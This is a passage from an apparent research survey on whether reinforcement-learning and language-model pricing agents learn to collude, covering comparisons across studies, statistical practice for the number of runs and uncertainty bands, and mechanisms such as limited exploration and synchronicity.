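Neither control is perfect. Removing memory shrinks the table from 3,375 cells to 15, and a seller that can learn 15 cells may still fail to learn 3,375. Setting the discount factor to zero keeps the full table but makes the estimates noisier. Both controls take little compute, so a benchmark should include both.

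### Twenty-four years of learning

At the midpoint of the grid, where $\beta = 10^{-5}$, the sellers took about 850,000 rounds on average to converge. With one price update every 15 minutes, that would take roughly 24 years. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, 2025) cites a 2018 figure for Amazon of one price change per product every ten minutes; at that rate, convergence would take about 16 years. Sellers who reprice once a day would need more than 2,300 years.

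The 850,000 rounds are largely a result of the exploration schedule, which the researchers set through $\beta$. Over a whole run, each seller picks about $1/\beta = 100{,}000$ prices at random, equivalent to nearly three years of pricing at 15-minute intervals. Its rival cannot settle while this continues, and Calvano and colleagues note that convergence comes only when experimentation has nearly ended. Convergence times from different studies are therefore hard to compare without knowing the $\beta$ used in each.

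Calvano and colleagues call the time scale of learning an open issue. They wanted to show that collusion is possible at all, so they used algorithms that learn slowly by design and let them interact for as long as necessary.

Calvano and colleagues also give reasons why slow convergence may matter less than it seems. Profits rise above the competitive benchmark long before convergence. Firms could also train their programs in a simulation, where a run takes a few seconds. But a firm would then have to simulate its rival's program as well, and when Calvano and colleagues rematched trained sellers with new partners, most of the extra profit disappeared at first. More advanced algorithms might also learn to collude faster, a possibility that several later studies address.

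### Deep learners in the same market

*Exploring Competitive and Collusive Behaviors in Algorithmic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Deng, Schiffer and Bichler, 2025) compared tabular Q-learning with deep Q-networks (DQN) and proximal policy optimisation (PPO). Pairs of identical sellers chose among 15 prices in three markets. One was the usual logit market. In the other two, buyers went to the cheaper seller, who could serve all of them in one market but only up to a capacity of 0.6 in the other (total demand at a price of zero was 1). The tabular sellers trained for a million rounds and the deep learners for 100,000, with 20 runs each.

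The table gives their approximate profit indices. The last column, calculated from the rules of each market, gives the index at the highest price on the grid that both sellers could charge without either gaining in a single round by changing its price alone.

| Market | Tabular | DQN | PPO | Highest one-shot equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.12 |
| Cheapest seller gets everyone | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.27 |
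| The same, with a capacity limit | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.34 | 0.49 |

In the capacity-limited market, for example, two sellers who both charge 0.143 earn 0.061 each. A seller that drops to the next lower price on the grid, 0.071, can sell only 0.6 units and earns 0.043, so neither has a reason to cut its price. This is ordinary competition, but its index is 0.49 because Deng and colleagues set the Nash price equal to cost and ignore the effect of the grid.

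No score in the last row is therefore evidence of collusion by itself, although Deng and colleagues report that the tabular sellers' prices clustered near the monopoly price there. The algorithms differ more clearly in the logit market, where the deep learners' scores are within the competitive range and the tabular sellers' scores are far above it. The tabular sellers' 0.6 is still well below the 0.85 in the original experiment. One possible reason is that Deng and colleagues stopped training after a fixed number of rounds instead of waiting for the pricing rules to stabilise.

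Another experiment put different algorithms in the same market. A tabular seller trained for a million rounds with a copy of itself, then stopped learning and faced a new DQN or PPO seller for 100,000 rounds. In the logit market, the tabular seller kept charging about 1.75 to 1.80, while the deep learner settled near 1.60. The deep learner's profit index was mostly above 1, and the tabular seller's was around 0.

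Deng and colleagues take this as evidence that deep learning is the better pricing method, but it also suggests that their tabular sellers were easy to exploit. A profit index of 1 is about 16 per cent more profit than the average tabular seller earned against other tabular sellers, whereas Calvano and colleagues had found that even an ideal opponent could gain almost nothing against their trained sellers. Deng and colleagues' tabular sellers let a rival undercut them round after round without punishing it effectively, so their high prices look more like spurious collusion. If so, the two studies disagree about Q-learning itself, and insufficient training is a likely cause.

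The other mixed market paired PPO with DQN. Because these algorithms update on different schedules, Deng and colleagues trained them in two parallel copies of the market and transferred the learned networks between the copies every 1,000 rounds. In the copy that trained PPO, the PPO seller settled near the Nash price, while the DQN seller drifted towards the monopoly price and earned only about the Nash profit. In the other copy, the two sellers' average prices were similar. Deng and colleagues conclude that a mix of algorithms makes high prices less likely. The evidence for this is fairly weak, since the DQN seller in the first copy ended up charging a high price even though the best reply to a rival at the Nash price is the Nash price.

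Another experiment varied which past prices the tabular sellers could observe. When they saw only their own price from the last one or two rounds, prices stayed near the Nash level. This fits the no-memory control of Calvano and colleagues, because a seller cannot punish a price cut it does not see. When they saw both sellers' prices, prices were higher but fell as the memory grew from one round to three. The fall probably reflects a lack of training, since a three-round memory of both prices needs a table of about 171 million cells, and a million rounds can reach less than one per cent of them.

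### Bandit algorithms

Bichler and colleagues argue that Q-learning is a poor guide to real markets because there is no evidence that many firms use it for pricing. They instead studied bandit algorithms, which ignore the rival's prices and learn faster. They consider these algorithms more practical for sellers with many products.

Their main theoretical result concerns mean-based algorithms, which almost never pick a price whose average profit so far is clearly below that of another price. In the logit market, for example, the chain of best replies runs from 1.925 down to 1.473. If nobody charges more than 1.925, no price above 1.662 is ever a best reply, so sellers eventually abandon those prices. At each further step they abandon more high prices for the same reason, and low prices are eliminated from below in the same way.

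Bichler and colleagues prove that this process ends at or next to the Nash price when demand is linear or when the cheapest seller gets all the buyers. They have no proof for logit demand, but they find numerically that only the equilibrium prices survive.

They also ran four common bandit algorithms, in versions that the theorem does not cover:

- Epsilon-greedy charges the price with the best average profit, except for occasional random choices.
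- Exp3 picks prices at random, with higher probabilities for those that have earned more.
- Thompson sampling keeps a range of plausible profits for each price, draws one value from each range and charges the price with the highest draw.
- UCB (upper confidence bound) adds a bonus to the average profit of rarely tried prices and charges the price with the highest total.

Bichler and colleagues had each pairing play five two-seller markets with 21 prices, ten times each, for 250,000 rounds. They set the zero point of their indices at the highest equilibrium on the price grid, which avoids the problem in the study by Deng and colleagues. Only pairs of UCB sellers ended clearly above that equilibrium, and their prices fluctuated and varied widely between runs. Almost all mixed pairs were close to competitive. The main exception paired two different versions of UCB, so prices can end above the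 equilibrium even when the sellers' software is not identical. Exp3 sellers got near the Nash price after roughly 50,000 rounds, or about a year and a half at one round every 15 minutes.

Bichler and colleagues conclude that people often overstate the risk of algorithmic collusion. Their results for bandits in small, simple markets support this, but some of their additional experiments are less reassuring. The price index fell with more UCB sellers but was still above the competitive level with ten. However, the abstract of the journal version of *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* describes the effect as vanishing when the number of sellers grows. In a more realistic simulation based on the US breakfast cereal market, with 24 products, about half of the Thompson sampling runs in one city ended with high prices. Bichler and colleagues suspect slow learning, but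 buyers would pay those prices while the sellers learned.

### High prices from deep learners

Schlechtinger, Kosack and colleagues (2024), in *By Fair Means or Foul*, used the same two deep learning algorithms as Deng and colleagues and got the opposite result. In markets with three or five identical PPO or DQN sellers, prices were above the monopoly level on average. Schlechtinger and colleagues ran each setting five times, with 10,000 episodes of 365 rounds per run. They interpret the oscillation of prices within an episode as a strategy of acting collectively as a monopolist.

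The rules of this market offer a simpler explanation. Unit cost is 1.00, the competitive price is supposed to be 1.01 and the monopoly price 1.50. Sellers do not pick a price directly. They choose a step $a$ from seven values ($0$, $\pm 0.01$, $\pm 0.14$ and $\pm 2$), and the new price is

$$p_{\text{new}} = \ln\left(1 + e^{\,p_{\text{old}} + a}\right).$$

This formula keeps prices positive but also raises them. A seller at 1.01 that chooses a step of zero moves to 1.32, and one that chooses a cut of 0.14 moves to 1.22. The only larger cut moves the seller to 0.32, far below cost. If the simulation follows the published formula, no seller can stay at the competitive price, and prices are almost bound to alternate between slow rises and sudden drops.

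The competitive price is also wrong for one of the three types of demand. In that version, all buyers always purchase, and seller $i$'s share of them is $(2-p_i)$ divided by the sum of the same term over all sellers. Solving for the one-shot Nash price with $n$ sellers gives

$$p^N = 2 - \frac{n-1}{2n-1},$$

which is 1.60 for three sellers and 1.56 for five. Prices above the supposed monopoly price of 1.50 are what competition would produce here.

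In a second scenario, Schlechtinger and colleagues hid the rivals' prices from each seller, and the outcome hardly changed. They interpret this as a sign that collusion is robust. By the logic of the control conditions, it instead suggests that the sellers were not colluding, because sellers that cannot see a price cut have little means of punishing it.

### Why the results differ

The bandit results contradict the 2020 experiment less than they seem to. Most bandits, like the memoryless sellers in that experiment's control condition, cannot condition their prices on what a rival did, and those memoryless sellers also priced close to the competitive level. UCB sellers have the same limitation, so high prices between them need a different explanation.

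Exploration is another possible explanation. Bichler and colleagues also trained pairs of Q-learning sellers for three million rounds in the logit market. Their prices ended up high, but rose late and abruptly, probably once exploration had become rare. PPO keeps some randomness in its choices throughout training, so a PPO seller may never give its rival the stable conditions in which Q-learning sellers coordinate. But the sellers in the 2020 experiment began to earn extra profits while they were still exploring, so continued exploration may weaken collusion without ruling it out.

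Deng and colleagues attribute the difference to how the algorithms use their experience. Tabular Q-learning updates its table immediately after each round, which helps two sellers settle on a profitable pair of prices. DQN learns from a random sample of past rounds, which breaks up the sequence of play, and PPO changes its policy only in small steps. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by switching these features off one at a time.

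It is also too early to call PPO a competitive algorithm. In the airline-style market of Friedrich and colleagues, PPO pairs scored higher than DQN pairs, the opposite of the result in the logit market. Settings such as network size and training length could matter as much as the choice of algorithm, and Deng and colleagues deliberately used the same untuned network design for both.

A more informative comparison would keep the logit market and its price grid fixed, let exploration fade to zero for every algorithm, and train until the pricing rules stop changing. It would then repeat each experiment with a discount factor of zero. If deep learners still priced competitively at the original discount factor, the learning method would be a much more convincing explanation than it is now.

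## How many runs are needed and how to state the uncertainty

The experiments in the previous section used between five and 1,000 runs per setting. The number matters because identical learning programs can settle on quite different prices when only the random numbers that drive their exploration differ.

In the main experiment of Calvano and colleagues, the pairs that settled on a shared constant price were spread over ten prices, from 1.62 to 1.97. The most common price, 1.78, accounted for only 19 per cent of these pairs. The profit index is about 0.49 at 1.62 and 0.99 at 1.97, so a researcher who ran the market once could have reported anything from half to nearly full collusion. This range covers only the simplest outcomes, as most pairs ended with unequal prices or in a cycle.

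### What counts as an independent run

The width of a confidence interval depends on the number of independent observations. For learning sellers, each independent observation is a training run, in which the sellers learn from scratch with a new random seed. Measurements within a run share the same learning history, so taking more of them does not show how other runs would have ended.

Suppose a study records the profit index in the last 1,000 rounds of each of five runs, and the standard deviation between runs is 0.112, as Calvano and colleagues found. A researcher who treats all 5,000 values as independent gets a 95 per cent interval of ±0.003 around the mean. Using one value per run widens the interval to ±0.14. If the sellers charge constant prices in those rounds, the wider interval is correct, because the other 999 rounds of each run only repeat the first.

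Measurements from the same run may also be similar without being identical. With $n$ runs and $m$ measurements in each, the data are worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{nm}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent observations, where $\rho$ is the intraclass correlation, the share of the total variance that lies between runs. *Who Leads and Who Collects* estimates $\rho$ from three 50-round segments of each run and gets values from 0.75 to 0.99, depending on the market. Twenty runs with three segments each are therefore worth 20 to 24 observations, not 60. The study sensibly averages the last 50 rounds into one number per run.

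Other forms of repetition have the same problem:

- Starting states. Once learning and exploration are off, a pair of Q-learning sellers follows fixed rules. In 914 of the 1,024 pairs in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, all 225 starting states lead to the same final prices or cycle, so restarting such a pair reveals nothing new about its long-run price.
- The two sellers in a run. They learned from each other, so their profits are one observation of the market.
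- Rematches. Ten training runs produce 20 policies and 180 possible matches between strangers, but there are still only ten runs. One odd policy would affect 18 of those matches.

*Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* tests how often prices return to their old level after a forced change, and uses 5,120 trials as its sample size, five for each of its 1,024 pairs. The difference from untrained sellers is so large that it would still hold if each pair were counted once, but the reported p-value, below $10^{-300}$, overstates the evidence because trials from the same pair are not independent.

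The problem is harder to spot when a study samples at several levels. In *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026) trained 1,000 policies in 500 games with different seeds. They then drew one policy for each of ten pricing strategies, played the strategies against each other from 100 starting states, and repeated this 40 times with new draws. Each pairing therefore has 4,000 matches from only 40 draws of policies.

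For the best strategy in their main setting, Luo and colleagues report an average score of 41 on a scale of 100, with a 95 per cent margin of 0.22. If the 40 draws were the unit, the score would have to vary between draws with a standard deviation of only 0.7 points. If all 4,000 matches counted as independent, the standard deviation would be about 7 points. The larger figure seems more plausible, in which case the margin is too narrow. (Their sellers keep learning during a match, so the starting state does make some difference.)

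| Study | Independent runs | Repeated measurements within them |
|---|---|---|
| Calvano and colleagues | 1,000 per setting | All points of a price cycle, averaged into one observation |
| *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* | 1,024 | 5 or 10 starting states per pair |
| Luo and colleagues | 500 | 40 draws of policies, with 100 starting states each |
| *Who Leads and Who Collects* | 20 per type of market | 50 final rounds, averaged into one observation |

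### How many runs to plan for

The usual 95 per cent interval for a mean is $\bar{x} \pm t\,s/\sqrt{n}$, where $s$ is the standard deviation between runs and $t$ is a multiplier that falls from 2.78 with five runs to 1.96 with very many. With $s = 0.112$, the intervals are:

| Runs | 95% interval for the mean profit index |
|---|---|
| 3 | ±0.28 |
| 5 | ±0.14 |
| 10 | ±0.08 |
| 20 | ±0.05 |
| 100 | ±0.02 |
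| 1,000 | ±0.007 |

Five runs are enough to show that a market with an average index of 0.85 is not competitive, but too few to show that one learning algorithm colludes a little more than another.

To compare two conditions, a researcher needs to choose the smallest difference $d$ worth detecting and the power, which is the probability of detecting a difference of that size if it exists. For 80 per cent power and a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level, the number of runs per condition is

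$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,s^2}{d^2}.$$

This gives 79 runs per condition for a difference of 0.05 in the profit index, about 20 for a difference of 0.10, and nearly 500 for a difference of 0.02.

These calculations assume that the runs are independent, that both conditions have the same standard deviation, and that there are enough runs for the mean to be roughly normally distributed. They also assume that $s$ is 0.112, which is far too low for many other markets. The table shows the same formula's results for some of these markets. The language-model markets have four sellers running the same model.

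| Market and measure | Standard deviation | Runs per condition to detect 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, profit index | 0.11 | 79 |
| Q-learning replication, price index | 0.18 | 213 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, profit index | 0.19 | 227 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, profit index | 0.39 | 936 |
| GPT-5 nano, profit index | 0.64 | 2,613 |

*Who Leads and Who Collects* used 20 runs per type of market. With that many runs, the smallest difference a comparison can detect with 80 per cent power is about 0.17 if the standard deviation matches that of the Claude markets, and about 0.57 if it matches that of the GPT-5 nano markets. A non-significant result from such a comparison is therefore weak evidence that two markets are equally collusive.

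A researcher who does not know the standard deviation can estimate it from a pilot, but should then plan more runs than the calculation gives. An estimate from 20 pilot runs could easily be a quarter too low, in which case the study would need almost twice the calculated number of runs.

Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) found in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* that computer scientists typically used only 3 to 10 runs. The team ran five algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games, then drew smaller samples from these runs to see what a typical study would have reported. With small samples, the algorithms could end up in the wrong order. The median score required closer to 50 to 100 runs, more than the 20 or 30 that many researchers believed were enough.

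Computing time is an obstacle to doing more runs in that field, where five runs on each of 50 Atari games can take more than 1,000 days of GPU time. A tabular Q-learning run in the pricing market takes seconds, so there is little reason to do only a few. Experiments with language models fall in between. A run in *Who Leads and Who Collects* takes 800 model calls, so 79 runs would take about 63,000 calls.

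### When the mean describes no run

Suppose 20 runs end in two clusters, ten with a profit index of 0.05 and ten with 0.85. The mean is 0.45, and the usual 95 per cent interval is 0.26 to 0.64. No run ended in that interval, and more runs would only narrow it around a value that never occurs.

Similarly, in the markets with four copies of a DeepSeek model in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, half of the runs settled at prices between 1.21 and 1.43, and the other half between 1.60 and 2.20. A regulator who saw only the mean price of 1.51 would expect mild overpricing in every market, but about half were competitive.

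Robust averages do not solve this. Agarwal and colleagues recommend the interquartile mean, which drops the top and bottom quarters of the scores and averages the rest. It works well when a few extreme scores distort the mean, but in the two-cluster example it drops five runs from each cluster and is still 0.45. If instead 16 runs ended at 0.85 and four at 0.05, the interquartile mean would be 0.85, which hides the four competitive runs. The median is unstable when the clusters are of similar size, because moving one run from the lower cluster to the upper one raises it from 0.45 to 0.85.

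It is better to show every run as a dot, or to plot the share of runs above each value of the index, which Agarwal and colleagues call a performance profile. A table can then give the share of runs in each outcome category with its own interval. The Wilson interval is a good choice for shares because it works well with few runs and near 0 or 100 per cent. If 10 of 20 runs are collusive, the interval is 30 to 70 per cent. None of the 20 markets with four GPT-5 nano sellers settled on stable prices, and the interval for that share is 0 to 16 per cent, whereas the simplest textbook formula would give zero with no uncertainty. Estimating a share near one half to within 5 percentage points takes about 385 runs.

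Non-parametric tests do not require normally distributed data. A permutation test shuffles the condition labels among the runs thousands of times and counts how often the shuffled labels produce a difference at least as large as the observed one. The Mann-Whitney test compares ranks, which in effect measures how often a run from one condition scores higher than a run from the other. Both tests can miss an important difference. If every run in one market scores 0.45, and the runs in another are split evenly between 0.05 and 0.85, the means are equal and each market scores higher in half of the comparisons, so the difference in behaviour is visible only in the full distributions.

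### Bands around a price path

Researchers often plot the average price over time with a shaded band. The band may show either the spread between runs or the uncertainty in the mean, and the spread can be much larger. With 1,000 runs, Calvano and colleagues know their mean profit index to within 0.007, but the next run could easily differ from that mean by 0.1 or more.

The standard deviation does not always describe the spread well. In a normal distribution with a mean of 0.849 and a standard deviation of 0.112, the middle 95 per cent of values would lie between 0.63 and 1.07. Values above 1 are impossible here, because no pair can earn more than the monopoly profit.

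In *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tanaka and Mahmood (2026) ran each of two algorithms 100 times on 59 simulated control tasks. About 68 per cent of the results departed significantly from a normal distribution in a standard test. In one task, 30 per cent of the PPO runs failed completely and fell outside a band of one standard deviation around the mean. Tanaka and Mahmood recommend the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile, and suggest highlighting the individual learning curves at the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles.

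Individual curves are especially useful for prices. If half the pairs alternate between 1.70 and 1.86, and the other half do the same one round later, the average is a flat line at 1.78. Calvano and colleagues had a similar problem when they averaged different sellers' pricing rules. The average rule was almost flat and set fairly competitive prices, although the individual sellers kept their prices high.

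Percentiles also need enough runs. With 20 runs, the 5th percentile depends almost entirely on the lowest one or two. In 2024, Patterson and colleagues recommended tolerance intervals, which widen the percentile range to allow for a small sample. Tanaka and Mahmood consider these rigorous but harder to interpret. A simple version uses the lowest and highest runs as the limits. With 20 runs, there is only a 61 per cent chance that these limits contain at least 90 per cent of all possible outcomes, and it takes 46 runs to raise that chance to 95 per cent.

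The bootstrap is a common way to estimate uncertainty about the mean path. From $n$ runs, the researcher draws $n$ at random with replacement and calculates their mean. The researcher repeats this 10,000 times and takes the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the means as the ends of a 95% interval. Each draw must take a whole training run with everything measured in it, because drawing single rounds would bring back the false independence described above.

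The bootstrap cannot make up for a small sample. With five runs and a standard deviation of 0.112, it gives about ±0.09, whereas the ordinary formula gives ±0.14. Agarwal and colleagues found that bootstrap intervals were reliable with as few as ten runs, but they had ten runs on each of 26 games, or 260 scores, which provide much more information than ten runs in a single pricing market.

Most published bands are pointwise, meaning each round has its own 95 per cent interval. These bands work for a question about one round chosen in advance, such as the rival's price right after a forced cut, but they are too narrow for a claim about the whole path. If a plot had 20 independent rounds, the chance that all 20 intervals contained the true mean would be $0.95^{20}$, or 36 per cent. Prices in neighbouring rounds are correlated, so the real figure is usually higher, but still below 95 per cent.

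A simultaneous band contains the entire mean path with 95 per cent confidence. To construct one, the researcher:

1. resamples whole price paths and calculates the mean path for each bootstrap sample;
2. measures its distance from the original mean in every round, in standard errors, and records the largest distance;
3. finds the value $c$ that 95 per cent of these largest distances do not exceed;
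4. draws the band $c$ standard errors above and below the original mean path.

For 20 independent rounds, $c$ would be about 3.0, so the band would be about 1.5 times as wide as a pointwise one. The wider band is needed to support a claim that average prices stayed above the Nash price throughout a punishment.

### Runs that stop early or never settle

A stopping rule can change the result if it ends some kinds of run sooner than others. *Who Leads and Who Collects* ran every market for 200 rounds because a pilot showed that the software's optional early-stopping rule would have cut off late price changes more often for some language models than for others.

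Calvano and colleagues waited until the sellers' rules stopped changing, but some runs may never settle. Dropping those runs biases the average. If 80 of 100 runs settle with an average index of 0.85 and the other 20 keep fluctuating around 0.40, the average is 0.76 with all runs and 0.85 without the unsettled ones. A study should set a maximum run length in advance, measure every run over a final window, and report the share that did not settle. If some runs crashed and their results are missing, the study can give bounds on the average. If the 20 unsettled runs in this example were missing instead, and their index could be anywhere from 0 to 1, the average would be between 0.68 and 0.88.

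*Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* trained its main population for a fixed 2 million rounds, then repeated its tests with sellers trained until their rules stabilised. This was a good check, but it covered only five pairs. Even a result that holds in all five is compatible with a true share of pairs as low as 57 per cent.

Researchers should also decide in advance when to stop adding runs. If they test for a difference after every ten runs and stop as soon as it is significant, the false-positive rate rises from 5 per cent with one test to about 14 per cent with five.

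### Choosing settings and making many comparisons

A researcher who tries many learning rates and reports only the most collusive result will overstate collusion. Suppose 100 settings all have the same true profit index and the researcher tries each with five runs. The best setting's measured index will be about 0.13 too high by luck alone. Calvano and colleagues largely avoided this problem by reporting all 10,000 settings with 1,000 runs each, where luck would add only about 0.014 to the best one. Researchers can avoid it with less computation by choosing the settings with one set of runs and reporting results from another set with new seeds. Every algorithm in a comparison should get the same amount of tuning.

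Reporting an algorithm's highest score during training has a similar effect. Agarwal and colleagues found that one algorithm had ranked above another in published results because its developers reported this maximum. The order reversed when both were scored in the same way.

The choice of markets can also decide the result. *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL* (Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed a multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) experiment on cooperating agents in the computer game StarCraft. Across all 14 maps, the algorithm QMIX outperformed VDN. On a subset of six maps, with a mix of difficulties common in the literature, the difference in final performance disappeared and VDN learned faster. Designers of a pricing benchmark should therefore fix the list of markets in advance and report results for all of them.

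If a benchmark has several markets, pooling them can give a precise overall average. The stratified bootstrap does this by resampling runs separately within each market. If the standard deviation is again 0.112, ten runs in each of eight markets would give an interval of about ±0.025 for the average profit index, but the interval for any single market would still be ±0.08.

Multiple comparisons need a correction too. With seven independent tests at the 5 per cent level, the chance of at least one false positive is 30 per cent. The Holm correction multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one less, and so on. *Who Leads and Who Collects* compares seven types of mixed market with markets of identical sellers. Its clearest result has a p-value of 0.017 in the permutation test, which the correction raises to 0.117. The corrected value for the same comparison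 is 0.049 with the Mann-Whitney test. The study had named the permutation test as its main test, which prevents it from picking the more favourable result. Agarwal and colleagues would avoid significance tests and report the size of the difference with its interval, which would also make the disagreement between these tests look less dramatic.

### What repeated runs of a language model vary

A new random seed gives a Q-learning seller a new learning history, but a language model is trained before the experiment begins, so every run uses the same trained model. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, runs of the same market differ only through sampling, in which the model assigns probabilities to possible next pieces of text and picks among them at random. The temperature setting, which controls how random the choice is, was 1.0 for all four models.

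Under this procedure, Gemini opened at 3.00 and Claude at 2.50 in every run, so all 20 markets with four Gemini sellers had identical first rounds. Lowering the temperature would make runs even more alike and narrow the interval, but it would not make the conclusion more general.

The right unit of observation depends on the claim. Twenty runs can show how Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite prices with one particular prompt. For a claim about language models in general, the study has four observations, one per model, and for a claim about different prompts it has only one. Having only one prompt matters because, as the study notes, earlier work found that seemingly innocuous changes in wording affect how much language models collude.

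Suppose the average profit index varies between reasonable prompts with a standard deviation of 0.15, and the index varies between runs of the same prompt with a standard deviation of 0.19. Eighty runs of one prompt would give an apparent standard error of 0.02, but the standard error would be 0.15 if the result were used as an estimate for prompts in general. Ten prompts with eight runs each would reduce that to 0.05 with the same total number of runs. The analysis should then treat each prompt's average as one observation.

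Companies can also change a model without notice. *Who Leads and Who Collects* collected its runs in two batches of ten on consecutive days and compared them. Only one of the 11 market types differed significantly, with an average profit index of 0.05 on the first day and 0.65 on the second. One significant result among 11 tests could well be chance. But with ten runs per batch, the comparison would detect only large changes, so it cannot rule out smaller ones.

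### What to publish

Gorsane and colleagues reviewed 75 papers on cooperative multi-agent learning and found that a third had no proper measure of uncertainty. Many also did not report how often they evaluated the agents or how many evaluation runs they used. Reported results for the same algorithm on the same task differed widely, even between papers that used the same software version and training length.

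Publishing the random seeds helps others reproduce a run, but Agarwal and colleagues point out that it does not show whether the result would hold with different seeds. Readers need the results of every run to judge that. A pricing study can easily provide a file with one row per run, containing the seed, the settings, the final prices, both indices, the outcome category and whether the run settled. If the study tests policies after training, each row should also identify the training run that produced them. Anyone who disagrees with the choice of unit, average or test can then redo the analysis. Gorsane and colleagues could show how much the choice of StarCraft maps mattered only because the original researchers had released the results of their individual runs.

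## How high prices arise without a collusive strategy

The quantity-setting sellers of Waltman and Kaymak restricted output even when they had no memory and so could not punish. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Collusion: Genuine or Spurious?*, blame the exploration schedule. These sellers chose action $a$ with probability

$$\Pr(a) = \frac{e^{Q(a)/T}}{\sum_{a'} e^{Q(a')/T}},$$

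where $Q(a)$ is the estimated value of the action and $T$, the temperature, controls how random the choice is. The temperature probably fell so fast that the sellers stopped experimenting before they had learned much.

Later studies found several other ways sellers can reach high prices without punishment. In each case, the sellers underestimate what a lower price would earn and rarely collect the evidence that would correct the estimate.

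### Too little exploration

Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin argued in 2023 that seemingly collusive prices come from imperfect exploration, not from sophisticated algorithms. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues summarise this line of work as showing that the learners reached high prices only when their ability to explore was limited, and that they kept too little information to make a threat.

*Learning to Charge More* (Chica, Guo and Lerman, 2026) proves that such an outcome is possible. Its sellers remember the last round's prices, experiment until a deadline using the formula above, and then always charge the price with the highest entry. Suppose the two bookshops from the first section start with every entry at zero and happen to price high in every round before the deadline. The entry for pricing high after both have priced high grows with each profit of 4, while the entry for pricing low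 stays at zero because neither shop has tried it. After the deadline, both shops price high forever and never discover that a low price would earn 6.

The proof gives a lower bound on the probability of lock-in at high prices. In the first two rounds each shop in effect tosses a coin, so the chance that both price high twice is 1/16. The growing entry then makes the high price more and more likely. With $\delta = 0.95$, $\alpha = 0.15$ and a constant temperature of 1, the bound is about 0.7 per cent, even if the experimentation phase is long. With 15 prices it is at most 1 in 50,625. These bounds are very cautious because they count only one of the many paths that lead to high prices. The theorem shows that lock-in can happen but gives little information about how often it does.

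The same proof works for the Nash price, provided that sellers earn a profit there. Two sellers can therefore get stuck at a competitive price for equally poor reasons, and chance in their early experiments determines which price they keep. Chica and colleagues also show that random starting values alone can determine the outcome, but their result holds only for sellers who barely learn while experimenting. At a learning rate of 0.15, two rounds of experimentation are too many for the result to hold.

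### Learning only from the price charged

A standard Q-learning seller updates only its estimate of the value of the price it has just charged. In 2022, John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes compared this rule with counterfactual updating, in which the seller also works out what every other price would have earned in that round and updates those estimates too. Sellers that cared only about current profit charged well above cost under the standard rule but priced competitively with counterfactual updating.

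The bookshop profits show why. A shop that makes this comparison after every round finds the low price more profitable by 1 or 2 each time, so its estimates soon rank the low price first. The standard learner instead compares the high price's profits in some rounds with the low price's profits in others, when the rival may have been charging a different price.

Counterfactual updating requires someone to supply information about demand, so *Genuine or Spurious?* does not regard these learners as completely unsupervised. Counterfactual updating also does not rule out real collusion, since Asker and his co-authors found that sellers using it could still learn reward-punishment schemes when memory and patience made them feasible.

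Their standard learners were also unusual in using optimistic initialisation, which sets every entry far above any profit the seller could make. When the seller tries a price, it earns less than the entry for that price, so the entry falls and another price's entry becomes the highest. The seller therefore tries different prices without any random choices, but it stops experimenting once the entries are in line with the profits it has been earning.

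*Genuine or Spurious?* tests whether revising one entry at a time is enough to produce high prices. Two sellers of identical products have a unit cost of 1, buyers pay up to 2, and there are 15 possible prices. The sellers have no memory and revise one entry at a time. With neutral starting values and random exploration, they almost always settled at about 1.07, the lowest price above cost. With optimistic starting values, they settled at substantially higher prices. Revising one entry at a time is therefore not enough to produce high prices if the sellers explore properly.

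### Experiments that coincide

In 2021, Karsten Hansen, Kanishka Misra and Mallesh Pai studied sellers that use UCB, the bandit algorithm that adds a bonus for rarely tried prices. UCB makes no random choices, so two identical sellers that start in the same way will test the low price in the same rounds. In the bookshop market, each would earn a profit of 2 from the low price and 4 from the high price, and neither would ever earn the 6 that comes from undercutting the other.

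Douglas, Provost and Sundararajan (2026), in *The Illusion of Collusion*, extend this to other bandit algorithms in a game with two prices. They trace high prices to what they call synchronicity, which is how often the rival makes the same choice in the same round. Let $s_H$ be the share of shop A's high-price days on which B also prices high, and $s_L$ the share of A's low-price days on which B also prices low. A's average profit is then $1 + 3s_H$ from the high price and $6 - 4s_L$ from the low one, so the high price looks better if

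$$3s_H + 4s_L > 5.$$

If B prices high on a share $q$ of days regardless of what A does, then $s_H = q$ and $s_L = 1-q$. The left side is $4-q$, which is always less than 5, so A ranks the prices correctly. If the shops always match, the left side is 7, so A ranks them incorrectly. If the matching rate is the same for both prices, A makes this error when the shops match on more than about 71 per cent of days.

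The results depend on how random the algorithm is:

- If both sellers keep experimenting at random forever, as in epsilon-greedy with a constant exploration rate, they never end up colluding in the long run.
- If their random experiments fade out, they sometimes do, depending on the sequence of early choices.
- If both use the same deterministic algorithm, they always do. A little randomness, for instance in how UCB breaks ties, may not be enough to prevent it.

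This fits the results of Bichler and colleagues, who found clearly elevated prices only between UCB sellers. It also weakens the argument that spurious collusion is harmless because firms would discard a program that fails to optimise. According to Douglas and colleagues, algorithms that never stop experimenting are suboptimal for the firm, whereas the other two groups are asymptotically optimal for a seller acting alone. A firm that tested software without a learning rival would therefore have good reason to choose a program that can lead to high prices.

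### Estimates that become linked

Sellers' prices can depend on each other even when the sellers experiment randomly and independently. Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, show that sellers' estimates can become correlated because each seller's profit depends on both prices. They call this spontaneous coupling.

Suppose the two bookshops have no memory, consider only today's profit and use a learning rate of 0.25. Both currently value the high price at 4.00 and the low price at 3.50. In round 1, shop A experiments with the low price. After that, each shop charges whichever price it values more.

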